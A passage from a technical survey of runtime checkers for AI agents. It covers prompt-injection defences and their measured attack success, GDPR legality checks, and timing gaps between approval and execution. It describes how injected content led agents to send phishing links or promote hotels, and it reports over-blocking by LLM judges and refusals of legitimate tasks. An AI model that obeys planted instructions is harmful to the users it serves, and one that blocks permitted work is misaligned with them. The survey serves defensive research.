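|---|---|---|---|---|
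| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 36.7% | 49.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 45.0% | 37.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 21.7% | 50.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.0% | 45.0% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

With ROPE, the agents kept 59% to 84% of their undefended benign utility. Among the other defences that held attack success below 10%, DRIFT had the highest benign utility, at 18.3% to 31.7%. It uses a model to judge departures from an expected plan. CaMeL, which fixes its whole program in advance, completed no tasks.

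Much of ROPE's benign utility comes from the router. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, benign utility was 18.3% when every value had to come from the request, and 25.0% with the default rules alone. Adding the router raised it to 36.7%. Accepting any value found in the environment gave almost the same utility, 35.0%, but let 30.6% of attacks succeed.

A weaker router can undo some of this protection. Claude Opus 4.8, the router in the main test, loosened 2 rules over the 60 tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67 and attack success rose to 5.8%. When the researchers ignored every change that loosened a default rule, no attack succeeded with any router, but benign utility with the three cheaper routers was only 15.0% to 18.3%.

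On AgentDojo, attack success with ROPE was higher, at 3.7% to 4.6%. Tailoring the attacks to ROPE made little difference, with rates of 2.8% to 5.0%. Ma and colleagues classified all 51 fixed attacks that succeeded on the two benchmarks:

| How the attack got through | Cases |
|---|---|
| Harmful content in the agent's reply to the user, with no tool call | 23 |
| Harmful content sent to a permitted recipient | 21 |
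| A sensitive value that the user had left to untrusted material | 7 |

In the first group, the agent recommended a hotel that the attacker wanted to promote. In a typical case from the second, the agent sent a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. These 44 cases resemble the false pressure report because the harm was in what the agent wrote.

ROPE also refused some legitimate calls. Across both benchmarks, the agents failed 215 of 411 tasks when nobody was attacking, and 96 of these failures included a refusal by ROPE. In 83 of the 96, the correct value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. One of these cases involved an unpaid electricity bill, much like the bill NOMOS refused to pay.

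### ActGov's solver-checked rules

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each proposed call and its context to a record with fixed fields. The fields include whether the task permits this tool, whether the call sends data outside and whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Ordinary code fills in the fields it can compute. A language model fills in those that require reading, but must choose from a fixed set of answers. Rules then allow or block the call using only the record.

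Some rules limit the tools and resources that a task may use. Others apply to every task, such as a ban on outbound actions triggered by planted text. The rest set conditions that the agent must meet before acting, for instance when a value's origin is unclear.

Because each field has a limited set of values, a solver can check the rules against every possible record before deployment. It looks for a record *r* and a decision *v* that satisfy this statement:

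```
r is a possible record
  ∧  the rules give decision v for r
  ∧  decision v breaks a safety requirement
```

If the solver finds such a case, the developers revise the rules. If none exists, the rules meet the stated requirement for every record. As with VeriGuard, this result doesn't cover mistakes the language model makes when filling in the fields.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 propose rules over ten rounds, with people reviewing them. Each benchmark pairs user tasks with attacks. They built the rules from half of these pairs and tested them on the other half. They split the pairs rather than the tasks, so the same user task could appear in both halves.

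On AgentDyn, between 3.6% and 11.1% of attacks succeeded against the four undefended models. With ActGov, the rate was 0.4% to 0.7%, or one or two attacks out of 280. Benign utility stayed at 66.7% for Qwen3.6-Flash but fell from 76.7% to 60.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest drop. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded with ActGov, and benign utility fell by 4 to 14 percentage points.

Rules built for one benchmark worked badly on the other. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 60.0% of AgentDyn tasks with the rules made for AgentDyn, but only 10.0% with the AgentDojo rules. On AgentDojo, switching to the AgentDyn rules reduced its completion rate from 75.5% to 22.4%. No attack succeeded with the swapped rules, because they blocked so much.

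The quality of the rules also mainly affected benign utility. When three models each wrote rules for AgentDyn without human review, attack success stayed at or below 0.7% with every set. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 53.3% of tasks with the best set and 28.3% with the worst, a difference that a company would miss if it measured only blocked attacks.

### LivePI's two-layer defence

Most of these experiments use simulated tools, but Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a live machine with a cryptocurrency wallet and working test accounts for email and chat. They ran 169 attacks on each of five models. Without an added defence, between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded.

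All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against every model. OpenClaw's own software was partly the cause, because it gave the model messages from other group members under the same label as the user's requests. A better model may not solve this, because the software has removed the information a model would need to tell the two apart. The software should keep each sender's identity attached to the message.

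The defence has two layers. The first searches incoming text for known attack patterns before the model reads it. The second applies fixed rules to each tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model tested with the defence, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero.

That zero includes calls held for review, so it is accurate only if the reviewer would refuse every harmful one. The researchers also wrote seven rules specifically for this set-up, including rules about wallet credentials. Zhao and colleagues say the defence targets the attacks in their benchmark, and they don't claim general protection.

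On 123 ordinary tasks, the agent made 899 tool calls. The defence held 8 of them for review and blocked 1. This interruption rate is low, but many of the tools had no custom rule, and the rate doesn't show how many tasks the agent finished.

### Language models as judges of actions

Instead of writing detailed rules, a developer can have another language model judge whether each tool call fits the user's task. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) makes this judge one of four layers in its design. The others are a sandbox for running code, short-lived access tokens for communication between agents, and a log that software can add to but not edit.

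The judge receives the task description and the proposed call, and answers "allow" or "block" with a one-sentence reason. Ge tested five models on synthetic calls in Chinese and English. The table covers 457 malicious and 464 legitimate calls in each language. Ranges in the table span the two languages.

| Judge | Malicious calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
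| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.3–95.8% | 27.5–29.2% | 0.5 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8–98.0% | 37.5–37.7% | 0.6–0.7 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.0–96.5% | 23.7–34.1% | 2.0–2.2 s |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.2–98.5% | 9.7–20.1% | 0.9–1.2 s |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0–95.4% | 3.2–12.3% | 1.0–1.1 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o mini | 91.9–92.6% | 1.9–6.7% | 2.8–3.0 s |

The judges caught most attacks, but their false alarms would cause trouble in everyday use. The two most accurate judges, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B, had false-positive rates of 3.2% and 9.7% at best. If errors are independent, a task with ten legitimate calls has a 72% chance of avoiding a wrongful block with GPT-4o mini and a 36% chance with Qwen2.5-14B. If one call in a hundred were malicious, a person reviewing the blocked calls would mostly see false alarms, because only about 23% of the calls blocked by GPT-4o mini and 9% of those blocked by Qwen2.5-14B would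 be attacks.

The last row of the table shows two judges in sequence. GPT-4o mini checks only the calls that Qwen3.5-9B flags, and the system blocks a call only if both flag it. This reduces false alarms but lets an attack through if either judge accepts it. Because the judges share some mistakes, the false-positive rate on the English calls was 6.7%, rather than the 2.9% expected if their errors were independent.

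Malicious plugins were harder to detect because they do the requested job but also do something hidden, such as sending a copy of the data elsewhere. The more accurate judges caught 75% to 94% of the malicious plugin calls. Ge recommends also using the sandbox and enforcing the plugin's declared permissions, so that protection doesn't depend on noticing the hidden action.

In a test of all four layers on 100 samples, the system intercepted 96% of attacks, with a median delay of about 980 milliseconds, of which the layers other than the judge took only about 18. Judges also caught 99% to 100% of attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark that other researchers built.

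In Ge's tests, the attacker knows nothing about the judge and doesn't adapt to it. Defences that depend on a model's judgement have generally performed worse when tested against attackers who do adapt. The main dataset is also weak because GPT-4o mini both generated the sample calls and served as one of the judges, and a single person checked only a tenth of the labels.

A judge can consider meaning, which fixed rules handle poorly, but it needs the relevant facts. Ge's judge sees only the task and the call, so it would have no instrument reading to show that a pressure report was false.

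### Comparing the results

Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against ROPE and 0.7% against ActGov, but these figures don't show which checker is stronger, because the two experiments got very different results even without a defence. Both tested GPT-4o mini on AgentDyn, and the undefended agent completed 46.7% of tasks in each. Attacks on it succeeded 49.6% of the time in the ROPE experiment and 11.1% in the ActGov one. With Progent as the checker, attack success was 14.6% in one experiment and 1.8% in the other. ActGov's test used only half of the attack pairings, and the attack texts, software or scoring may also have differed. Ma and colleagues, for example, corrected three scoring rules that could count an attack as successful when it had changed nothing.

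How much a checker can contribute also depends on the model. The three newer models in the ActGov experiment resisted more than 91% of the AgentDyn attacks without a defence, whereas Qwen2.5-7B followed most of the instructions in Aljumaily and colleagues' test. Blocking nearly all attacks on a model that would otherwise follow most of them is better evidence about the checker, but it is little evidence of how a newer model would behave when a checker refuses its calls.

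Small task sets make low percentages look more precise than they are. Even if future attacks resembled LivePI's, zero successes in 169 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.8%. In Aljumaily and colleagues' test, one task out of 13 produced every success against the strongest checker. A second such task in the suite might have doubled the larger model's 7.7% with no change to the checker. The researchers chose the mix of tasks and didn't weight the figure by how often such tasks occur in practice.

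The researchers who built the defenses also chose most of the attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote their own tasks, and Zhao and colleagues fitted rules to the environment in which they then measured success. Ma and colleagues tested attacks tailored to ROPE, but they used AutoDojo, which several of them had built. They ran it for six rounds per attack. Stronger evidence would come from an outside team that chose its own tasks and attacked a finished checker for as long as it wanted.

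## Tests of automated legality checks

In the attack experiments, the rules came from a benchmark's developers or from the user's request, so somebody could always settle what a rule meant. The same is true of a permission checker at the Berlin shop, because the shop set the 200-euro refund limit and can clarify it. A legality check, however, applies rules that parliaments wrote and courts interpret, and the shop may learn that it misread one only when a regulator objects.

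A legality check must first determine which country's law applies, then apply rules that have exceptions and contain terms open to interpretation, such as "necessary". Sometimes the available facts and rules don't give an answer, so the check must be able to return "unclear" as well as "lawful" or "unlawful".

### Finding the applicable law

The user, the person the data is about, the server and the company may all be in different countries. The GDPR applies to companies established in the EU. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) notes that the law also applies to companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The Berlin shop is established in the EU, so the GDPR applies to it wherever the customer lives.

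If the customer lives in São Paulo, Brazilian law may apply too. The privacy laws compared in *Global Web, Local Privacy?* generally protect people in a country regardless of where a company processes their data. Canada's statute doesn't address this, and courts there ask whether a case has a "real and substantial link" to Canada, which a checker can't look up in a table.

Knowing that the GDPR applies may still not be enough to judge whether an action is legal. The GDPR leaves many details to the member states but, as *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations* (2026) points out, has no rule on which state's data protection law applies. For example, a child can consent alone to an online service's use of their data at 16 in Germany and at 14 in Austria. If a 15-year-old in Vienna opens an account with the Berlin shop, the checker can't determine from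 the GDPR which age limit to use.

The server's location matters for the language model as well as for the tools. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a paper on agents in finance, notes that an agent adds new points where data can leave a protected environment, including the server that runs the model. If the Berlin assistant's model runs in the United States, the order record leaves the EU as soon as the model reads it. This happens before the translator proposes any transfer, so a legality check that covers only tool calls would miss it.

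### The Berlin transfer under the GDPR

Suppose the customer lives in Munich, and the order record contains her name, address, purchases and date of birth. The American processor has signed a processing contract and the standard clauses that the European Commission approved for data transfers, but it hasn't joined the certification scheme that the Commission accepted in 2023 as adequate protection for transfers to US companies.

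| Question | What the checker looks up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the GDPR apply? | The shop's place of business, personal data in the record | Yes |
| May the shop use this data for a refund? | Its sales contract with the customer | Yes |
| Has the processor signed a processing contract? | Contract register | Yes |
| Does the 2023 decision cover the processor? | List of certified companies | No |
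| Do approved clauses cover the transfer? | Signed clauses, the shop's assessment of US law | Yes |
| Does the processor need every field? | List of fields needed for refunds | Unclear for date of birth |

The "no" in the fourth row doesn't make the transfer unlawful, because the certification scheme and the clauses are alternative grounds. The checker therefore needs different logic for alternatives and for requirements:

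```
alternative grounds:  met if any one holds, failed if all fail,
                      otherwise unclear
requirements:         lawful if all are met, unlawful if any one fails,
                      otherwise unclear
```

The date of birth makes the transfer's legality unclear, so the executor should hold the transfer. The translator could propose the call again without that field, or a lawyer could decide whether refunds ever need it. An engineer could then add the lawyer's answer to the list of fields so the question won't come up again. A checker that can only answer yes or no would have to either approve the transfer with the date of birth or reject it as illegal, and its log would not show that the question was unresolved.

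### A planner with a separate legal checker

Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner*, built a system that checks whole plans for moving personal data between countries. It has no language model. The planner is a search algorithm that breaks a task into smaller steps, and the legal and ethical checkers are separate modules that specialists in each country could write and run on their own servers. The modules work in a loop:

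1. The planner finds the cheapest plan for the task and sends it to the legal checker.
2. The legal checker examines each action and reports whether the plan is legal.
3. The planner sends the next-cheapest plan, and continues until it has enough legal plans or runs out.
4. The ethical checker picks one of the legal plans. It ranks them by six criteria in a fixed order, starting with the security of the machines, the sensitivity of the data and the risk of bias. A criterion matters only when plans tie on all the earlier ones.
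5. The executor carries out the chosen plan one action at a time and reports the results. If circumstances change, the planner may revise the plan and consult the checkers again.

The ethical checker never rejects a plan. If every legal plan is objectionable, it still picks the one that ranks highest.

In the tests, a company has seven connected sites, some outside the EU. A typical task is to load customers' data, compute recommendations from it and deliver the results to a site outside the EU. The legal checker uses Prolog, a logic programming language, and a database of which sites are in the EU and which items of data their owners allow to leave it. A simplified rule of this kind, written here for illustration, might be:

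```
illegal(move(Item, From, To)) :-
    in_eu(From), \+ in_eu(To),
    \+ may_leave_eu(Item).

legal(Plan) :-
    \+ (member(Action, Plan), illegal(Action)).
```

In Prolog, `\+` means "cannot be proved". Hayashi and colleagues chose the language partly because this feature suits laws with exceptions. Here, moving data out of the EU is illegal unless the program can prove that the owner gave permission.

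Prolog treats a missing fact as false, which can be safe or unsafe depending on where the fact appears in the rule. If the database has no record of permission to move the data, the program blocks the move, which is the cautious result. But if somebody forgot to list a German site as being in the EU, the program can't prove that the data starts in the EU, so it allows the move. A checker with an "unclear" outcome could report that the site's location is missing.

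The check also simplifies the GDPR considerably because it depends on the owner's permission. Under the GDPR, a person's explicit consent is only a narrow exception to the rules on transfers, and the Berlin transfer depended instead on a contract and approved clauses. The checker would refuse that transfer if the customer hadn't given permission, and allow it if she had, even without a processing contract.

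### The cost of keeping facts current

A legal plan can become illegal halfway through. In one test, a customer withdraws permission for an item just after the system has loaded it, and the planner has to finish the task with other data. Hayashi and colleagues compared three ways of keeping the checkers informed:

- **Default:** only the planner stores the changing facts. The checkers ask it for each fact they need, and the planner requests a new check after every action.
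- **All-subscription:** each checker keeps its own copy of every changing fact, and the planner sends updates.
- **Subscription:** each checker declares in advance which facts its rules depend on and keeps copies of only those. The planner skips the check if an action succeeded and changed none of them.

| | Default | All-subscription | Subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between modules, eight scenarios | 365,024 | 1,280 | 416 |
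| Computing time, eight scenarios | 120.4 s | 120.4 s | 67.4 s |
| Messages, permission withdrawn once | 41,069 | 157 | 47 |
| Computing time, permission withdrawn once | 3.4 s | 3.7 s | 0.8 s |
| Computing time, permission withdrawn twice | 86.0 s | 86.0 s | 49.7 s |

Storing copies eliminated nearly all the messages, but it reduced computing time only when the planner also skipped unnecessary checks. All the modules ran on one laptop, so the times exclude network delays. If the checkers were on other servers and each message took 10 milliseconds, the 41,069 messages in the third row would add almost seven minutes, compared with about half a second for 47 messages.

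With the subscription method, if the author of the legal rules forgets to declare a fact, the planner might not request a new check when an action changes that fact. The method can still be slow. Withdrawing permission twice led to about 50 seconds of computing on a network of only seven sites.

### What judging each action misses

The legal checker classifies a plan as legal if every action in it is legal. Such a checker can miss harm from a combination of permitted actions, as in the earlier example of the lamps archive. It can also miss a plan's failure to do something the law requires. A company generally has to delete personal data that it no longer needs, so a plan that uses the data and never deletes it may break the law even though every action in it is legal.

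An action's legality can also depend on what someone does later. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* cites a 2023 judgment against SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The EU's highest court held that the GDPR's limits on automated decisions apply to calculating a credit score if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding on a contract. A checker that has access only to the calculation can't determine whether these limits apply.

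*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines compliance rules over the agent's path. Each rule takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and returns a probability of violation. The rules can account for earlier steps, but failing to make a required deletion becomes a violation only once the deadline has passed.

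### Four GDPR rules over a record of events

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built a checker with this kind of memory, called C-Trace. It records messages, tool calls, consents and requests for erasure as a sequence of events *e₁*, *e₂* and so on. It labels each event with the categories of personal data it carries, *C(e)*, and the purposes it serves, *Π(e)*. Before an action goes ahead, ordinary code tests four rules:

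```
P1  ∀i, c ∈ C(eᵢ), π ∈ Π(eᵢ):
      processes(eᵢ, c) ∧ π ∉ LegInt  ⟹  ∃j < i: eⱼ = Consent(·, π, ⊤)

P2  ∀i, π ∈ Π(eᵢ):  π ∈ Declared

P3  ∀i:  eᵢ = ToolCall(·)  ⟹  C(eᵢ) ⊆ ⋃ { necessary(π) : π ∈ Π(eᵢ) }

P4  ∀i, j:  eᵢ = Erasure(·, s) ∧ j > i  ⟹  ¬discloses(eⱼ, s)
```

- **P1, consent:** if an event processes personal data for some purpose, an earlier event must record consent for that purpose. Purposes marked as a legitimate interest, such as customer support, are exempt.
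- **P2, purpose limitation:** every purpose must be on the list that the company declared.
- **P3, data minimisation:** a tool call may carry only the categories of data necessary for at least one of its purposes.
- **P4, erasure:** once a person has asked for erasure, no later event may disclose that person's data.

Somebody has defined every open term in the rules in advance. For customer support at a test shop, "necessary" data means the email address and the order number, so C-Trace would block a date of birth without flagging the case as unclear. The erasure rule omits the GDPR's exceptions, such as the one for records that the law requires a company to keep, but a company can add them.

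C-Trace treats a user's statement such as "I already consented to marketing yesterday" as ordinary text. It counts only consent that the application itself recorded, for example when the customer ticked a box. The GDPR requires a company that relies on consent to be able to prove it, and a claim in a chat is weak evidence. At the Berlin shop, the person typing may be an employee who can't consent for the customer, and a planted instruction could contain the same sentence.

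### C-Trace's results with perfect and imperfect labels

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents, for a shop, an airline, a medical service and a bank. All four ran on GPT-4o mini and were told not to refuse requests, so that the results would reflect the checker alone. Each agent faced 400 attack conversations designed to make it break one of the four rules.

Without a checker, the shop agent sent marketing without consent in every conversation designed to cause it. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data, reduced this only to 98% of them, because it checks each message separately and can't detect whether the customer consented earlier. When C-Trace had perfect labels, no attack succeeded against any agent, and it blocked none of the harmless conversations.

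With perfect labels, C-Trace detects every violation by construction, so the zero result confirms that the code works as intended. In more informative tests, the researchers randomly removed labels for categories of data to see how many attacks would get through, and separately added false labels to see how many harmless conversations C-Trace would obstruct.

| Share of labels removed or added | Highest attack success | Highest false-positive rate |
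|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

These are the worst results for any agent and type of attack. Attacks that used data for an undeclared purpose never succeeded, but the researchers had left the purpose labels intact, so the test doesn't show what happens when the labels are wrong. Real classifiers also make systematic mistakes, such as failing on a particular language, and an attacker could exploit those more easily than random ones.

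The researchers wrote the rules in three programming languages, and all three versions gave the same results on every conversation compared, which rules out many coding errors. To partly check their reading of the law, they gave a language model the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge 251 violations. The model agreed with the test's verdict on 88% of them, but on only 71% of the consent cases, where it was debatable whether using a support channel required consent.

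### Language models as legal checkers

A language model can read a legal rule without anyone first turning it into code. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh tested this in *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (2025), using 200 invented cases under a Japanese rule that limits the use of personal data to its stated purpose. In one version, a single model agent judged each case. In the other, three agents separately assessed the law, the business context and the risks, and a fourth combined their assessments.

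| Type of case (50 each) | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly lawful | 16% correct | 90% correct |
| Clearly unlawful | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Lawful because the person consented | 48% correct | 58% correct |
| Ambiguous | 40% correct | 40% correct |
| All cases | 51% correct | 72% correct |

The single agent called most of the lawful cases unlawful, and 37 of the four agents' 42 additional correct answers came from fixing this mistake in the clearly lawful cases. The four agents did no better on ambiguous cases and took 9.3 seconds per case instead of 1.4. Both versions used GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model, so the percentages don't measure what current models can do. The test's design is a more lasting problem, because it allowed only "compliant" and "non-compliant" as answers, even for cases the researchers had written to be ambiguous. An agent therefore could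 not get credit for recognising that a case was unclear.

In *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, October 2026), a newer model got a perfect score on much easier material. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 15 texts against 13 legal instruments, mostly from Canada and Quebec, and separated all 5 lawful texts from all 10 unlawful ones. The texts were statements by fictional governments, not actions by an agent, and the violations were obvious, such as an embargo on essential medicines for civilians. The model also received the same short summary of the legal material for every text, so it may have recognised the violations without using the law. The researchers calculate that a perfect score on 15 texts is consistent with a true accuracy of about 80%.

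*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides more relevant evidence for agents that act. It tested seven models on 600 harmless requests that an agent could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully under EU law, in areas including data protection. Code compared the arguments of the agent's tool calls with a list based on the legislation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3% of scored runs, and the worst in 38.1%. Adding the relevant legal text to Gemini's prompt made almost no difference, which supports enforcing such rules outside the model. The scores may underestimate cautious models, because the benchmark excluded runs in which the agent didn't call the necessary tool.

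### Keeping several legal systems apart

Newer models can recall a lot of law but can also attribute it to the wrong jurisdiction. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may need a guardian's approval; in California, the minor may be able to cancel it; and in Germany, it may need a parent's consent. The test has 6,149 multiple-choice questions on contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law in these three places. The tasks are to answer under one named law, to choose the option with the right conclusions for all three, or to match each conclusion from a pool to its jurisdiction.

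| Model | One named law | Right combination | All three matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |

This suggests that, in a legality check, ordinary code should use the company's records to determine which laws apply, then ask the model about one named law at a time. For a customer in São Paulo, the code would ask about the GDPR and Brazilian law separately and combine the answers itself.

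The near-perfect scores probably overstate the models' ability. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three other language models agreed on the answer and its legal sources, which removed many questions that models find difficult. The test also doesn't cover data protection. Even when the question named the law, the four models' citations scored only 46 to 61 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong sources. A lawyer reviewing the checker's log would therefore often find a correct conclusion that cites the wrong article.

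### Rules with dates

A rule can also be right for the country but wrong for the date. The EU's AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for many of its duties on high-risk AI systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. A checker with the original date would have started enforcing duties that the EU had postponed six days earlier. Each rule therefore needs a record of its versions:

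```
high-risk duties, first group
  version 1:  applies from 2026-08-02   replaced on 2026-07-27
  version 2:  applies from 2027-12-02   not replaced
```

The old version of a law should stay in the record, because older law often governs older events. Language models are bad at identifying which version applies. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Chinese court judgments from 2022 to 2024, after a new Civil Code had replaced several earlier laws. The models had to name the correct version of the provisions that governed each case. Every model scored above 70% on cases under the new code and below 25% on cases under the old laws. GPT-5.4 scored 23.7% on the old-law cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 2%.

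The models failed even though they had most of the relevant knowledge. When asked directly, they told old provisions from new ones 88% to 100% of the time and correctly answered over 80% of questions about when each version applies. But when they read a case, they mostly chose the newer law. A hint about the timing of laws raised GPT-5.4's score to 41.6%, which is still far too low for a checker.

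Models answer questions about changed laws better when software chooses which version of the law they read. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests models on 312 questions about German statutes that had changed. In one question, a tenant sends an email in February 2025 objecting to an eviction. The objection is valid because the law has not required a handwritten signature since 1 January 2025, but a model trained on older text may get this wrong. The paper's software finds the date of the events in the question and gives the model only the legal text in force on that date. This substantially improved answers to every type of question. Web search helped unreliably and often led models to apply current law to old events.

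Someone still has to keep the versions up to date, and a model isn't yet reliable enough to do this alone. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test in which language models applied amendments to a statute and got the text exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. A person should therefore compare each new version with the official text before the checker uses it. A court ruling can also end a rule immediately, as the second ruling on data transfers to the United States did in 2020.

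### False locations and conflicting laws

The experiments with legal checkers took locations as given, though locations are easy to get wrong. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* studied websites under different countries' laws by visiting them through servers in those countries. A customer can use the same method to appear to be in another country, so an IP address is weak evidence of where someone lives. For the Berlin shop, the delivery address is better evidence. The contract register is better evidence of a processor's location than what the processor types into a form. If the sources disagree, the checker can apply the laws of all the possible countries, or return "unclear" if that doesn't settle the matter.

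A correct server address can also mislead the checker. A processor may store the order records in Frankfurt while its support staff read them from another continent, which can count as a transfer under the GDPR. The checker needs to know who can access the data as well as where it is stored.

When two laws apply to an action, the checker can require the agent to satisfy both, unless one requires what the other forbids. Suppose an American court orders the US processor to hand over the Berlin customer's record. The GDPR recognises a foreign court's order only if it rests on an international agreement, so unless another ground allows the disclosure, the processor must break one of the two laws. Some legal rule languages, such as LegalRuleML, let the author state which rule prevails. That works within one legal system, where lawyers can say that a specific rule overrides a general one, but there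 is no neutral ranking between German and American law. Refusing by default isn't safe either, because the processor would be disobeying the court. The checker should hold the action, record both rules and any deadline, and pass the case to a lawyer.

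## Measurements of changes between check and execution

In the tests of legality checks, a customer could withdraw consent and make a plan illegal partway through. Any approval can become invalid in this way, because the order, the account balance and the employee's rights can all change while an approved call waits to run, even though the executor's code is fixed. The interval between approval and execution is called the time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

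Suppose the Berlin employee changes departments just as the assistant processes the 120-euro refund:

```
10:00:04  checker reads the staff directory: refund limit 200 euros
10:00:04  checker approves the refund and puts it in the executor's queue
10:00:06  manager withdraws the employee's right to make refunds
10:00:09  executor takes the refund from the queue and pays 120 euros
```

Every component worked as intended. The checker's answer was correct for the state *s* at 10:00:04, but the payment happened in a later state, in which nobody had authorised it. Confirming that the order was unchanged would not have prevented the payment, because only the employee's rights had changed.

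### The same gap in operating systems

Some older security tools wrapped system calls, the requests that programs make to an operating system's core, the kernel. The wrapper inspected each request before the kernel acted on it. It looked like a reference monitor because it ran in the kernel's protected area, intercepted every call and was fairly small.

*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) showed that a program could change some arguments, such as file names, after a wrapper had checked them. These arguments stayed in memory that the program could still write to. The wrapper copied an argument to check it, and the kernel later made its own copy to use, so the two copies could differ. Of 23 wrappers supplied with one toolkit, 16 had at least one timing flaw. Some of the flaws affected logs, which could then record a different action from the one that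 ran.

One fix is to pass all the arguments once, in a single message, so that the wrapper checks the same values that the kernel uses. This doesn't help if a value stays the same but its meaning changes, for example when a file name starts to refer to another file. Watson favoured moving the checks into the kernel, which can keep an object locked while checking and using it.

In one toolkit, the gap between check and execution often lasted only a few millionths of a second, but the attacks succeeded every time because the attacking program ran on the same machine and could influence the timing. An agent may leave a gap of several seconds while its model decides what to do.

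### TOCTOU-Bench

Few researchers have measured this gap in agents. Only two of the 39 papers covered in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* deal mainly with it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) built a test called TOCTOU-Bench from 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. It labels 56 of the tasks as vulnerable because an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. A task can get this label even if nothing changes while it runs, so the benchmark measures exposure to the problem, not actual harm.

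They tested three defences with GPT-4o:

- **Prompt rewriting:** a model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **State integrity monitoring:** GPT-4o labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and software stops the agent and alerts the user when such a pair comes up. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences, but only 14% of those the agent planned itself.
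- **Tool fusing:** software replaces a risky pair of calls with one tool that makes both calls in immediate succession. On the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls the agent made) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight trajectories to five, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

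The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans. It may count only the trajectories that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight. In that case, the true share would be much higher both with and without the defences.

Fusing had the clearest effect, but it suits only pairs of calls where the model doesn't need to reason about the first result before making the second call. A fused tool still makes two calls, so another program can change the data between them unless the service locks the data.

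### Browser agents on changing pages

A browser agent looks at a page and spends several seconds choosing an action, and the page can change before the agent acts. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites, including eBay and Yahoo Finance. Each case had a simple instruction and a rule for deciding whether a page change had caused the agent to go wrong.

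| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription window covers the link the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700, above the user's limit of $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that handled layout changes select a button by its identity in the page's code, whereas the other seven click at screen coordinates. Selecting a button by its identity does not protect against a change in the price beside it.

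The study shows that agents rarely notice when a page changes between observation and action, but it doesn't measure how often such changes happen in ordinary use. The artificial pages changed on a schedule, and the researchers chose the real sites because their content changes.

To fix this, Jiang and colleagues had the browser record changes to the page's content, structure and layout while the model was computing its next action. The software checks this record just before the agent acts. If anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested one agent on 14 cases, running each ten times. The agent failed in every case without the check, and adding a warning about page updates to its prompt made no measurable difference. With the check, it never acted on a changed page.

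The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, which is negligible compared with the 5 to 15 seconds the model takes. Interruptions are a bigger problem, because a harmless advertisement refresh can also cancel an action. The 0% failure rate includes runs in which the agent stopped, and the study doesn't report how many tasks the agent finished with the check on.

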